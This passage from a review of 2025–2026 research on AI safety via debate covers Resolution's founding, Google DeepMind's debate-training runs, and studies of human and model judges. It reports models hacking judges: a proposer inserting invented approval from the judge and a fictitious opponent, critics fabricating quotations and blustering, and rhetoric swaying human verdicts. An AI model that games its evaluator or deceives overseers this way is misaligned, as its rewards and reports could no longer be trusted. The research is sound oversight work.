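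In February, UK AISI said that applications for another round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

### From Sequent to Resolution

Irving had left by then. He wrote that he was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, would continue to advise the institute, and planned to start a non-profit. In June 2026 he and Pfau announced the non-profit, Sequent, together with Alex Holness-Tofts, also from the alignment team, and four people from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. More members of both groups were to join them. Clark (2026) reported the launch in *Import AI 461* under the founders' slogan, "Alignment is not on track".

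Two weeks later the founders renamed the non-profit from Sequent to Resolution. Irving explained that a friend and former colleague had launched a formal verification company, also called Sequent, about a month before they launched theirs.

The founders argued for a large organisation mainly because they thought no single approach to alignment was very likely to succeed. They wanted it to pursue several, so that progress on one could fill a gap in another. In their example from debate, complexity theory may show that a debate game has a safe equilibrium, but this is useless if practical training cannot reach it. Timaeus's research on learning might help to show whether it can, a question the 2025 safety case had left open.

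A larger organisation can also afford the computing power for AI systems that do research, and the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their newest models. Irving and his co-founders hope to automate much of their work, using proofs and experiments as separate checks on what the AI systems produce. They are not confident that this will succeed in time, even if the systems are not scheming. The 2025 safety case covered this same use of AI, and no one has yet supplied the evidence it lacked.

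They say they chose not to join an AI company because they believe safety research there has settled on too few ideas, and because they want to be free to raise the alarm if they find only obstacles. Irving's is the only personal reason on record for leaving the government, and these arguments do not explain why the others left.

In August, Resolution reported in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it would receive $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part is about three times the Alignment Project's entire £27 million fund, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to that fund ($7.5 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). Only some of the grant will support debate, which the founders list as one method within scalable oversight, one of five areas they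 hope to cover. Resolution has since added a team on agent foundations, the theory of what it means to be a rational agent.

### Debate research in London

Some related work continues in London at Arcadia Impact, which had already run research programmes with UK AISI. It applied to the Alignment Project with a plan to hire a team to work with the institute's alignment researchers. It began hiring once the institute approved the funding, and by mid-2026 the team had eight members. They ran the best-of-N debate experiment that Arcadia Alignment published that year.

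It is less clear how much debate research remains inside the institute. In August 2026 the Alignment Project's website still offered grant holders the help of UK AISI's alignment team, but the website may not have been updated. Buhl and Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the safety case with Pfau and Irving, are not among Resolution's named founders, but they may have left the institute anyway. When Reed (2026) asked Irving on the 80,000 Hours podcast what the institute should do next, Irving named tests of dangerous capabilities, defences against misuse and loss of control, and advice to governments, but did not mention debate.

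### Irving's view in 2026

Irving still thinks setting capable systems against each other could solve much of the problem. He gave Reed the example of Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate could choose when to call a vote. Johnson watched senators come and go, and called the vote when those in the chamber favoured him. Irving said an equally skilled opponent would have pointed this out, and everyone would have agreed to change the rule. AI developers can design their game from scratch, so they may be able to build in such an opponent.

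Like debate, this works only if onlookers recognise a trick once someone explains it. Model judges in the 2024 logic debates of Kenton and colleagues sometimes failed to do so.

He is less hopeful about relying on debate, or anything else, without better theory. As he sees it, AI companies plan to combine scalable oversight with training models to have a good character and monitoring them closely. He thinks this could work, but all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in important ways, and he expects a sharp change once models pass that level. He recalled Sparrow, a DeepMind model that learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

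Irving told Reed that superintelligence could arrive in two or three years, though it might take 10 or 20. He also said that governments should slow AI development now. He regards negative results as useful too, because if theory or experiments showed that one kind of training fails above human level, companies would know to abandon it and governments would have a stronger reason to slow development.

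## Reinforcement learning on debates in 2026

Google DeepMind announced plans to train debaters almost two years before it published any results from that training. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) reviewed the inference-time study by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate helped little except when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan thought the debaters had argued quite well and blamed the weak results on the model judges. They planned to train judges to be better stand-ins for people, then train the debaters through debate and see whether the results improved.

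Kenton and colleagues published the training results in August 2026. They used an ordinary small Gemini model as the judge and left it unchanged throughout, rather than training one to imitate people, as earlier planned. They tested whether debate training made the proposer better at solving problems.

### The case for model judges

In the blog post accompanying the paper, Kenton and colleagues explain why they expect models to do most of the judging in future training. Many of the most impressive abilities of current systems come from training on mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. But these checks cover only part of what people want, since code can pass its tests and still be hard for others to maintain. For writing or open-ended research, there may be nothing that software can check, so the reward has to come from someone's judgement.

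Reinforcement learning needs verdicts on thousands of attempts at a task, and people are too slow to provide them. A single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words of English, or about 50 hours of reading. An autonomous agent's full output would also be very hard to judge directly, even for an expert, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out.

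A model judge is fast enough, but a model trained against it learns to exploit its mistakes. This happened in every set-up Kenton and colleagues tried without a critic. They suspect it would happen with any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. They also worry that an agent that earns rewards by rewriting the tests it was meant to pass may develop a general tendency to act as if the ends justify the means. They consider preventing this the main purpose of debate training, ahead of using debate on tasks designed to teach honesty.

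The plan to train debaters is older than the emphasis on reward hacking. In 2024 Shah and colleagues described the aim as supervision close to what a human would give if they completely understood the reasons behind a system's output. Both this aim and reducing reward hacking require accurate rewards, but the 2026 work starts from reward hacking because it is a practical problem that developers already have.

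The 2018 proposal and the plan in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* both relied on human verdicts to train a model judge. In Google DeepMind's 2026 account, people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules, but no longer evaluate the models' outputs directly.

The audits then have to catch the judge's systematic errors. In mathematics, the auditors have an answer key. For tasks without one, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model that is kept out of the training. This could work for experiments on small models, but developers training their most capable model would have no stronger one to audit it.

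### Google DeepMind's training runs

Kenton and colleagues used a private set of problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. They trained on half and tested on the other half. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

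A debate has two turns. The proposer writes a solution ending in a final answer, and the critic writes a short critique. Both can reason privately first, but the judge sees only the finished text. The judge gives eight verdicts. The proposer's reward is *r*, the fraction of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. The critic receives a penalty if it exceeds a word limit.

Roughly half of each training batch was for teaching the model to propose solutions, and the rest was for teaching it to criticize them. To train the critic, the program generated one solution, sampled several critiques of it, and obtained the judge's verdicts on each. The model then learned from the rewards for those critiques.

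The researchers compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, which has no critic, and with RLVR, which uses the answer key and serves as an approximate upper limit. The highest accuracy on the test problems was as follows:

| Training method | Peak proposer accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| RLVR | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Using the answer key instead of the judge raised the score by 4.67 percentage points (77.30 − 72.63). Adding a critic raised it by 2.11 points (74.74 − 72.63). Debate therefore closed about 45% (2.11 / 4.67) of the gap between using the judge alone and using the answer key.

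Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important than the two-point gain. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy soon began to fall while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its highest value. The researchers could find the critic-free run's peak only because they had the answer key. Developers without an answer key would see the reward still rising and have no reason to stop training, so their final model's accuracy could be far below the 72.6% in the table.

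The judge's performance followed the same pattern. Its Matthews correlation coefficient fell steadily without a critic and remained stable for much longer with one.

### How the models behaved

Without a critic, the proposer learned to include invented approval from the judge and an opponent called Bob in its solutions. Its instructions mentioned Bob, but no opponent took part. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

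In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 is finished by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes next and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it later in the afternoon. The judge accepted the proposer's solution, which included remarks that Bob could find no flaws and that the judge would find the argument easy to follow.

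With a real critic, the proposer did not learn to do this, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. The critic conceded many debates at first but rarely did later. Instead, it mainly pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real. Quibbling sometimes won one or two of the eight verdicts but seldom a majority.

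In a problem about minimizing a product, for instance, the proposer used a value that no real numbers satisfying the conditions could produce. The critic explained this in a few sentences, and the judge checked the claim and rejected the answer. In another debate, the proposer correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence. The critic accused it of contradicting itself, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

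Rewards influenced the models' behavior more than instructions did. After training, critics told to confirm correct solutions behaved the same way as critics told to make the strongest possible case against every solution. Kenton and colleagues also tried telling the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. Early in training, it sometimes gave itself away by writing that it was supposed to be wrong. Later it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as usual. They call this a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive through training might not stop so easily.

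Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training to check whether the players were cycling through strategies without improving overall, as Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the proposer for about the first 40%, and neither clearly improved afterwards. Kenton and colleagues saw no obvious cycles, but they compared only nearby stages, so they could have missed a slower cycle. Play that has stopped improving is also not necessarily close to an equilibrium.

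### How reliable the comparison is

The 45% figure combines three groups of runs: three ordinary RLAIF runs that differed only in their random seeds, four debate runs, and a single RLVR run. Three of the debate runs had word limits of 50, 100 and 150, and the fourth used different instructions for the critic. The four debate runs behaved similarly, which is some reason to treat them as one group.

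Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence. The share of the gap recovered is even less certain. Debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap if RLVR's true accuracy were at the lower end of its interval, but about 23% if debate's true accuracy were at the lower end of its own.

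The two methods also learned at different speeds. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the model, to a quarter of its usual value. The proposer also received only half of each batch. Slower learning may therefore explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but it would not easily explain why the proposer's accuracy stayed level for more than half of the run after it stopped improving.

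Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly how debate keeps the judge reliable or why accuracy levels off below the RLVR result. They suggest that accuracy peaks higher because the judge stays reliable, which lets the proposer keep learning mathematics for longer before persuasion earns more reward.

Other ways of helping the judge did not work. Having the judge compare two solutions to the same problem and choose the better one led to faster hacking. When the proposer had to divide its solution into short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster than in ordinary RLAIF, perhaps because the formatting rules interfered with the model's mathematical reasoning.

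### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

In further runs, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. They also tried adding a third turn, in which the proposer replied to the critique.

Hacking was fastest without a critic, slower with one, and slowest when the proposer could also reply. The proposer's accuracy improved in the same order. Training with the handicapped judge and a reply produced a proposer nearly as accurate as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. The reply gave no advantage with the normal judge, whose performance was already stable.

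This is better evidence that rebuttals help judges than earlier experiments had produced. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges did equally well whether or not the debaters could reply to each other. But those judges could compare two opposing cases about a story, while the handicapped judge had to decide whether a single objection was genuine, something the proposer was well placed to explain.

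The debates were less encouraging. With the handicapped judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations of its own. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when the debate included a reply. Kenton and colleagues call this "a tentative positive update" for longer debates, but say they had hoped for better behaviour from both players.

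### The limit on the critic's words

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues report in the blog post that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. The critic beat right and wrong answers alike, so the proposer couldn't learn from the results which answers were right.

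Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. At 150 words, the critic still became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The researchers now think that without such limits, debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default.

They attribute the critic's advantage partly to the order of turns. The critic sees the solution before deciding how to attack it, while the proposer has to write something that will survive any attack. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt, and accept that it may lie as long as the proposer's first answer improves. But they admit that the critic fell short even of this standard, because much of what it wrote was bluster about catastrophic and irrefutable flaws.

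The 150-word limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. It also restricts what the experiment can show about debate in general, because a short critique of a competition problem is very different from the long exchanges in the 2018 proposal and leaves little room for the obfuscated arguments that ended OpenAI's programme.

It is also hard to train a critic to convince the judge of the correct verdict, even if the critic knows it. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may change its verdict too rarely, or its verdicts may be too inconsistent, for the critic to learn from.

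The task created another difficulty, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. Even after the critic exposes a faulty step, the judge may have to solve the problem itself to find out whether the answer is wrong. In the theory of debate, by contrast, a judge can rule against a player after checking one disputed step. A task that required sound reasoning throughout would match the theory more closely but be harder to grade automatically.

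### A concurrent experiment with a weaker judge

Another group trained debaters at about the same time and saw the judge get worse. Their debater was the open model Qwen3-30B, and their main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the two hardest of the five levels in MATH, a standard set of competition questions.

The study compared reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), training without a critic, and two forms of debate. The shorter form had a proposal and a critique. The longer one added a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic. A run had about 100 steps of 512 debates each, roughly 51,000 in total, and cost around $250. A person who spent ten minutes on each debate would need more than four years of full-time work to judge them all.

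The proposer became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, its final accuracy under both forms of debate was between the results for training without a critic and for RLVR, as the group had predicted. But in the longer form, judge accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh language, often calling a complete solution incomplete. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first, then denounce the solution in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The group repeated the experiment with Qwen3-30B as its own judge. That judge was almost perfect at the start, so debate had little room to help. It too came to reject more correct answers, but more slowly.

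The proposer could still improve, presumably because right answers remained more likely to win than wrong ones. It is unclear how long this would have continued, because a critic that kept improving might have removed that difference. The published curves are better evidence of how a critic can hack a judge than of how much debate helps, because they come from a single random seed and the group had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for training without a critic.

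Kenton and colleagues think the difference between the two experiments comes largely from the problems. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH questions, and they suggest that this is why the other group limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Their own model still had much room to improve at both solving problems and criticizing solutions.

The difficulty of the problems also affects how often the critic can win honestly. If the proposer is right 95% of the time, the critic can win honestly in only one debate in twenty and has to mislead the judge to win any of the others. Gemini started out slightly less accurate than its judge, so at least a third of its answers were wrong and a critic could often win by finding a real mistake. Judge hacking would therefore be more likely on easy problems, even with the same judge and rules.

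The two experiments also used different judges and rules. Llama 3.1 8B appears to have been easier to intimidate than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the Gemini critic had a word limit. When Google DeepMind removed that limit or handicapped the judge, its critics also began to bluster and make things up. Both experiments therefore indicate that a critic trained to win will exploit a judge if it can. In an October 2026 review of both, Carro and colleagues still list judge exploitation as an open problem for debate training.

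### Adding a critic without training it

Arcadia Alignment tried to find out which part of debate makes it effective. Its researchers used best-of-N sampling instead of training to vary the optimization pressure on the proposer and the critic separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles in the main experiments, and a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged.

They chose 28 questions that Sonnet usually got wrong but sometimes got right. These were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and formal proofs in the programming language Lean. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500.

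With a pool of *N* solutions ranked by score, best-of-*n* sampling selects the one in position *k* from the bottom with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that all *n* draws fall at or below position *k*, and the second is the chance that they all fall below it. With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the highest-scoring solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if one were picked at random. The researchers used the same formula in reverse to select critiques.

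Without a critic, selecting solutions that the judge liked raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding an unselected critique corrected the drop on the programming problems and also helped with the Lean proofs. A reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Giving the proposer more space to think worked less well than debate on the programming problems and puzzles but better on the proofs.

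Choosing stronger critiques made almost no further difference. Arcadia Alignment calls this a null result for self-play but does not conclude that a trained critic is useless. There were too few questions to detect a small benefit. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems because they found an input that made the program give the wrong output. On another problem, even the best critic could not find such an input, and selecting more persuasive critiques made the proposer less accurate.

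An invented example shows why a stronger critic may make no difference in a test of this kind. Suppose the judge gives these scores to a right answer and a wrong one:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Typical critique | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Strongest critique | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Without a critic, the wrong answer ranks first. A typical critique moves the right answer into first place, and the strongest critique makes its lead much larger without changing which answer is selected. The larger lead can still matter in reinforcement learning, because a bigger gap in reward is easier to learn from when the verdicts are noisy.

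A follow-up analysis in the comments on Arcadia Alignment's post compared two uses for extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques greatly improved the choice of solutions. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one added little, except on the programming problems when the proposer could reply. Much of the benefit of a critic in these experiments may therefore come from less variable scores, which don't require the critic to try to win the debate.

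### Why the studies disagree about training the critic

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about an untrained critic. When they trained the proposer against a fixed critic in preliminary runs, the results were similar to or worse than training with no critic, so they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. They give no accuracy figures for these runs, which makes this one of the paper's less certain findings.

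The simplest explanation that fits the results is that a fixed critic helps until the proposer learns to beat it. The proposer can learn a trick that always gets past the critic in reinforcement learning, but not in best-of-N sampling, which treats each question separately. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that this kind of learning happens with judges. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, the ability to win over the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did.

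Researchers at Arcadia Alignment allow for this explanation, suggesting that a stronger critic might become useful once the proposer has begun to exploit the ordinary one. In some of their experiments, accuracy began to fall at the highest levels of selection, but they had too few samples to test much stronger selection.

The untrained critics may also have differed in quality. Arcadia Alignment instructed its critics never to concede, so they were fully adversarial from the start, while Google DeepMind's critic often conceded early in training and had to learn to object. A critic that already attacks every answer has less to gain from training, at least by honest means. However, Arcadia Alignment's critics could not reason privately before writing. They sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, and by then the judge had little reason to trust them. Training or private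 reasoning might have reduced this problem.

Training the critic is still risky. A critic that keeps learning can respond to the proposer's new tricks, but it can also find tricks of its own, as the experiment with Qwen3-30B showed. Google DeepMind's word limit reduced the critic's own tricks enough for its responses to the proposer to be useful on one collection of mathematics problems. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train proposers for equally long against fixed and learning critics, with the same judge, problems and word limit. None of the three groups has published that comparison.

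## Studies of judges alongside the training work, 2025–2026

Inference-time studies continued while other groups prepared and ran debate training. Most earlier studies had tested whether debate helps a judge answer correctly, and by 2025 that seemed to depend on the task and the judge. The newer studies examined the judge more closely, because a trained debater learns whatever the judge rewards. Elasky and colleagues, for example, treat debate mainly as a way to label answers for use as rewards, and only secondarily as a way to help a person. Others tested judges who already held an opinion, or gave one debater rhetorical techniques that might sway people.

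### Judges with strong opinions

The NYU experiments had not resolved the 2018 worry about judges' existing beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The researchers recruited 68 of 650 candidates, 34 who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it.

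Each judge first said whether a claim was true. The judge then spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. All the advisers could cite sources, and the judge could ask questions. Judge accuracy changed as follows:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
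| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Overall, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that this advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 for sceptics. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and the advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, mainstream judges kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

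The paper gives two p-values for the sceptics' 4.7-point advantage, 0.2 in the text and below 0.01 in a figure caption. The 0.2 value is much more plausible given the number of sessions, so the advantage could easily be due to chance.

Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings compared with consultancy, but they were still only slightly better than always reporting 50% confidence. The judges' Brier score, the average squared difference between their confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% would score 0.25.

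In a second study, GPT-4o judged the claims while role-playing each human participant, with the same background and beliefs about COVID-19. It was right 78.5% of the time after debates in which the debaters knew this background. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as the human participants. Rahman and colleagues suggest that persona-based judges could help supervise advanced models. Their experiment is a weak test of this idea because GPT-4o was also the debater and its training data may have covered many of the claims.

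### People who corrected false beliefs

Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects for their October 2026 paper. They wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about each of ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges were not experts, but no information was hidden from them.

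The five human experiments had 507 participants, each judging one topic. About half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

The two groups started ten points apart, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. People who are only guessing may guess differently the second time, which alone would pull a group that starts at 41.3% back towards 50% and could account for as much as half of the rise. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. On final answers alone, debate leads by nine points, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people improved after a debate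 than that debate works better than consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction extended beyond the statement under debate. Judges read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time (95% interval, 49% to 67%), which is consistent with either a real carry-over or guessing.

Two findings suggest how to get better verdicts from the same people. The first is that more confident judges were more accurate. Among judges who had read a debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall but 74.0% for those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 gave an accuracy of 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts.

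Combining people's verdicts helped. When votes were weighted by each person's stated confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028), the highest final figure for any human protocol. Under a simple majority vote, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Carro and colleagues obtained the voting results by regrouping answers from their other experiments, so these results do not independently confirm that debate works.

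### Model judges on the same questions

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models. The table shows six of them, judging without any instructions about what to believe, with the human result for comparison:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
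| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could not help them much.

To get judges who were wrong more often, the researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. This lowered accuracy before debate to around 50%. Debate raised it significantly for GPT-4o (53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (50.3% to 60.1%), but not for the other three commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards its assigned beliefs, and when these were false, its accuracy dropped from 13.1% to 8.1%.

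It is unclear how much this reveals about real beliefs, because the instructions asked the model both to answer from an assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the mixed results may reflect how each model balanced those two requests.

The title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, is broader than the results, because three of the five commercial models improved significantly in at least one setting. It fits Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open models better. Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge model in all the single-model panels.

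Voting gave those panels no significant improvement, seven judges were no better than three, and forcing three judges to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and those with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one. Seven-member panels that mixed models did better, with discussion raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the theory that juries help less when their members make the same errors. However, the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the researchers could not tell which kind of variety mattered.

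### Rhetoric aimed at human judges

A debater rewarded by people might learn to win them over by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how far style alone can shift a verdict, using four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect.

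For each story, the researchers made one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered debate, one side used one of four rhetorical techniques designed to exploit a bias in human judgement, such as speaking longer or using needless jargon. The researchers gave the technique sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other side, to separate its effect from the effect of being right. After exclusions, 369 people remained, each of whom had judged one debate.

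The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). If people would otherwise have split evenly, about 59 in 100 would choose that side. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment therefore supports the claim that rhetoric of this kind sways verdicts, but it does not establish which techniques are responsible.

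Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using the technique and moved none the other way. They regenerated the rest. The 8.6-point estimate therefore comes from debates selected for their likely influence, and ordinary attempts at the same techniques might have a smaller effect.

They also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this to speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story, with that side going first in two stories and second in the other two. The difference may have arisen simply because two of the mysteries were easier.

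Liu and colleagues conclude that people's susceptibility to rhetoric weakens debate as a source of training signals but does not make it hopeless. They suggest giving judges checklists and explicit criteria, as some researchers have proposed for courts. Two comparisons in their data offer some support for this idea. People who correctly identified the side using a rhetorical technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. Neither comparison proves that a checklist would help, because careful readers may both notice more and judge better.

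Liu and colleagues told the debaters to use the techniques, so it is unknown whether training would produce them. Training rewards whatever wins, so it could find more effective ones. But self-play would make the techniques available to both sides, whereas in this study at most one side used them in each debate. If their effects cancelled out, they would distort the reward less than these results suggest.

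### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues asked when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The proposer solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and the judge could see the problem and the solution. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic.

Their main measure, macro-F1, starts from two quantities for each kind of answer. For right answers, precision *P* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall *R* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. For wrong answers, the same definitions apply to rejection. Then

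$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{right}} + F_1^{\text{wrong}}}{2}$$

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal use an example to show why they prefer macro-F1 to plain accuracy. Suppose a proposer is right 60.8% of the time and the judge accepts every answer. The judge is then 60.8% accurate, even though it never identifies a wrong answer. Its F1 is 0.756 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.378.

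The table shows how much debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself, with the figure for consultancy first and debate second.

| Task | Debater and judge | Gain (points) | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
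| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers regard as the safer estimate. The gains for the pairings that benefited therefore range from roughly 7 to 16 points. The improvement came mainly from rejecting wrong answers.

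Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain:

- The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer.
- The judge must treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the failed pairings, it tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment cannot show whether one alone would be enough. The researchers describe the pattern as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. They ruled out a more obvious predictor, whether the debating model was better at checking answers than at producing them, because this was true in all five pairings, including the two where debate had no effect.

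The June post added three pairings on mathematics, where the results were less clear-cut. The gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing on programming, did better in debate than in consultancy. But its macro-F1 was 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 when the judge saw only the proposed solution, which is the closest of these conditions to ordinary RLAIF. For this pair, debate avoided the harm that one-sided advocacy caused but did not improve on judging the solution alone.

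The post also raises doubts about how much judges check. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably hard for the judge too, which would explain some of this drop. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think much of the judge's performance probably comes from "rubber stamping" a better-informed critic.

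A judge that copies the critic would be a serious problem in training, because its rewards would be only as reliable as the critic, and debate training rewards the critic for winning. In these experiments, the critic had no incentive to mislead and was free to agree, so the results may be a best case for what a critic can contribute. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate studies objected that the setup was closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to adversarial debate.

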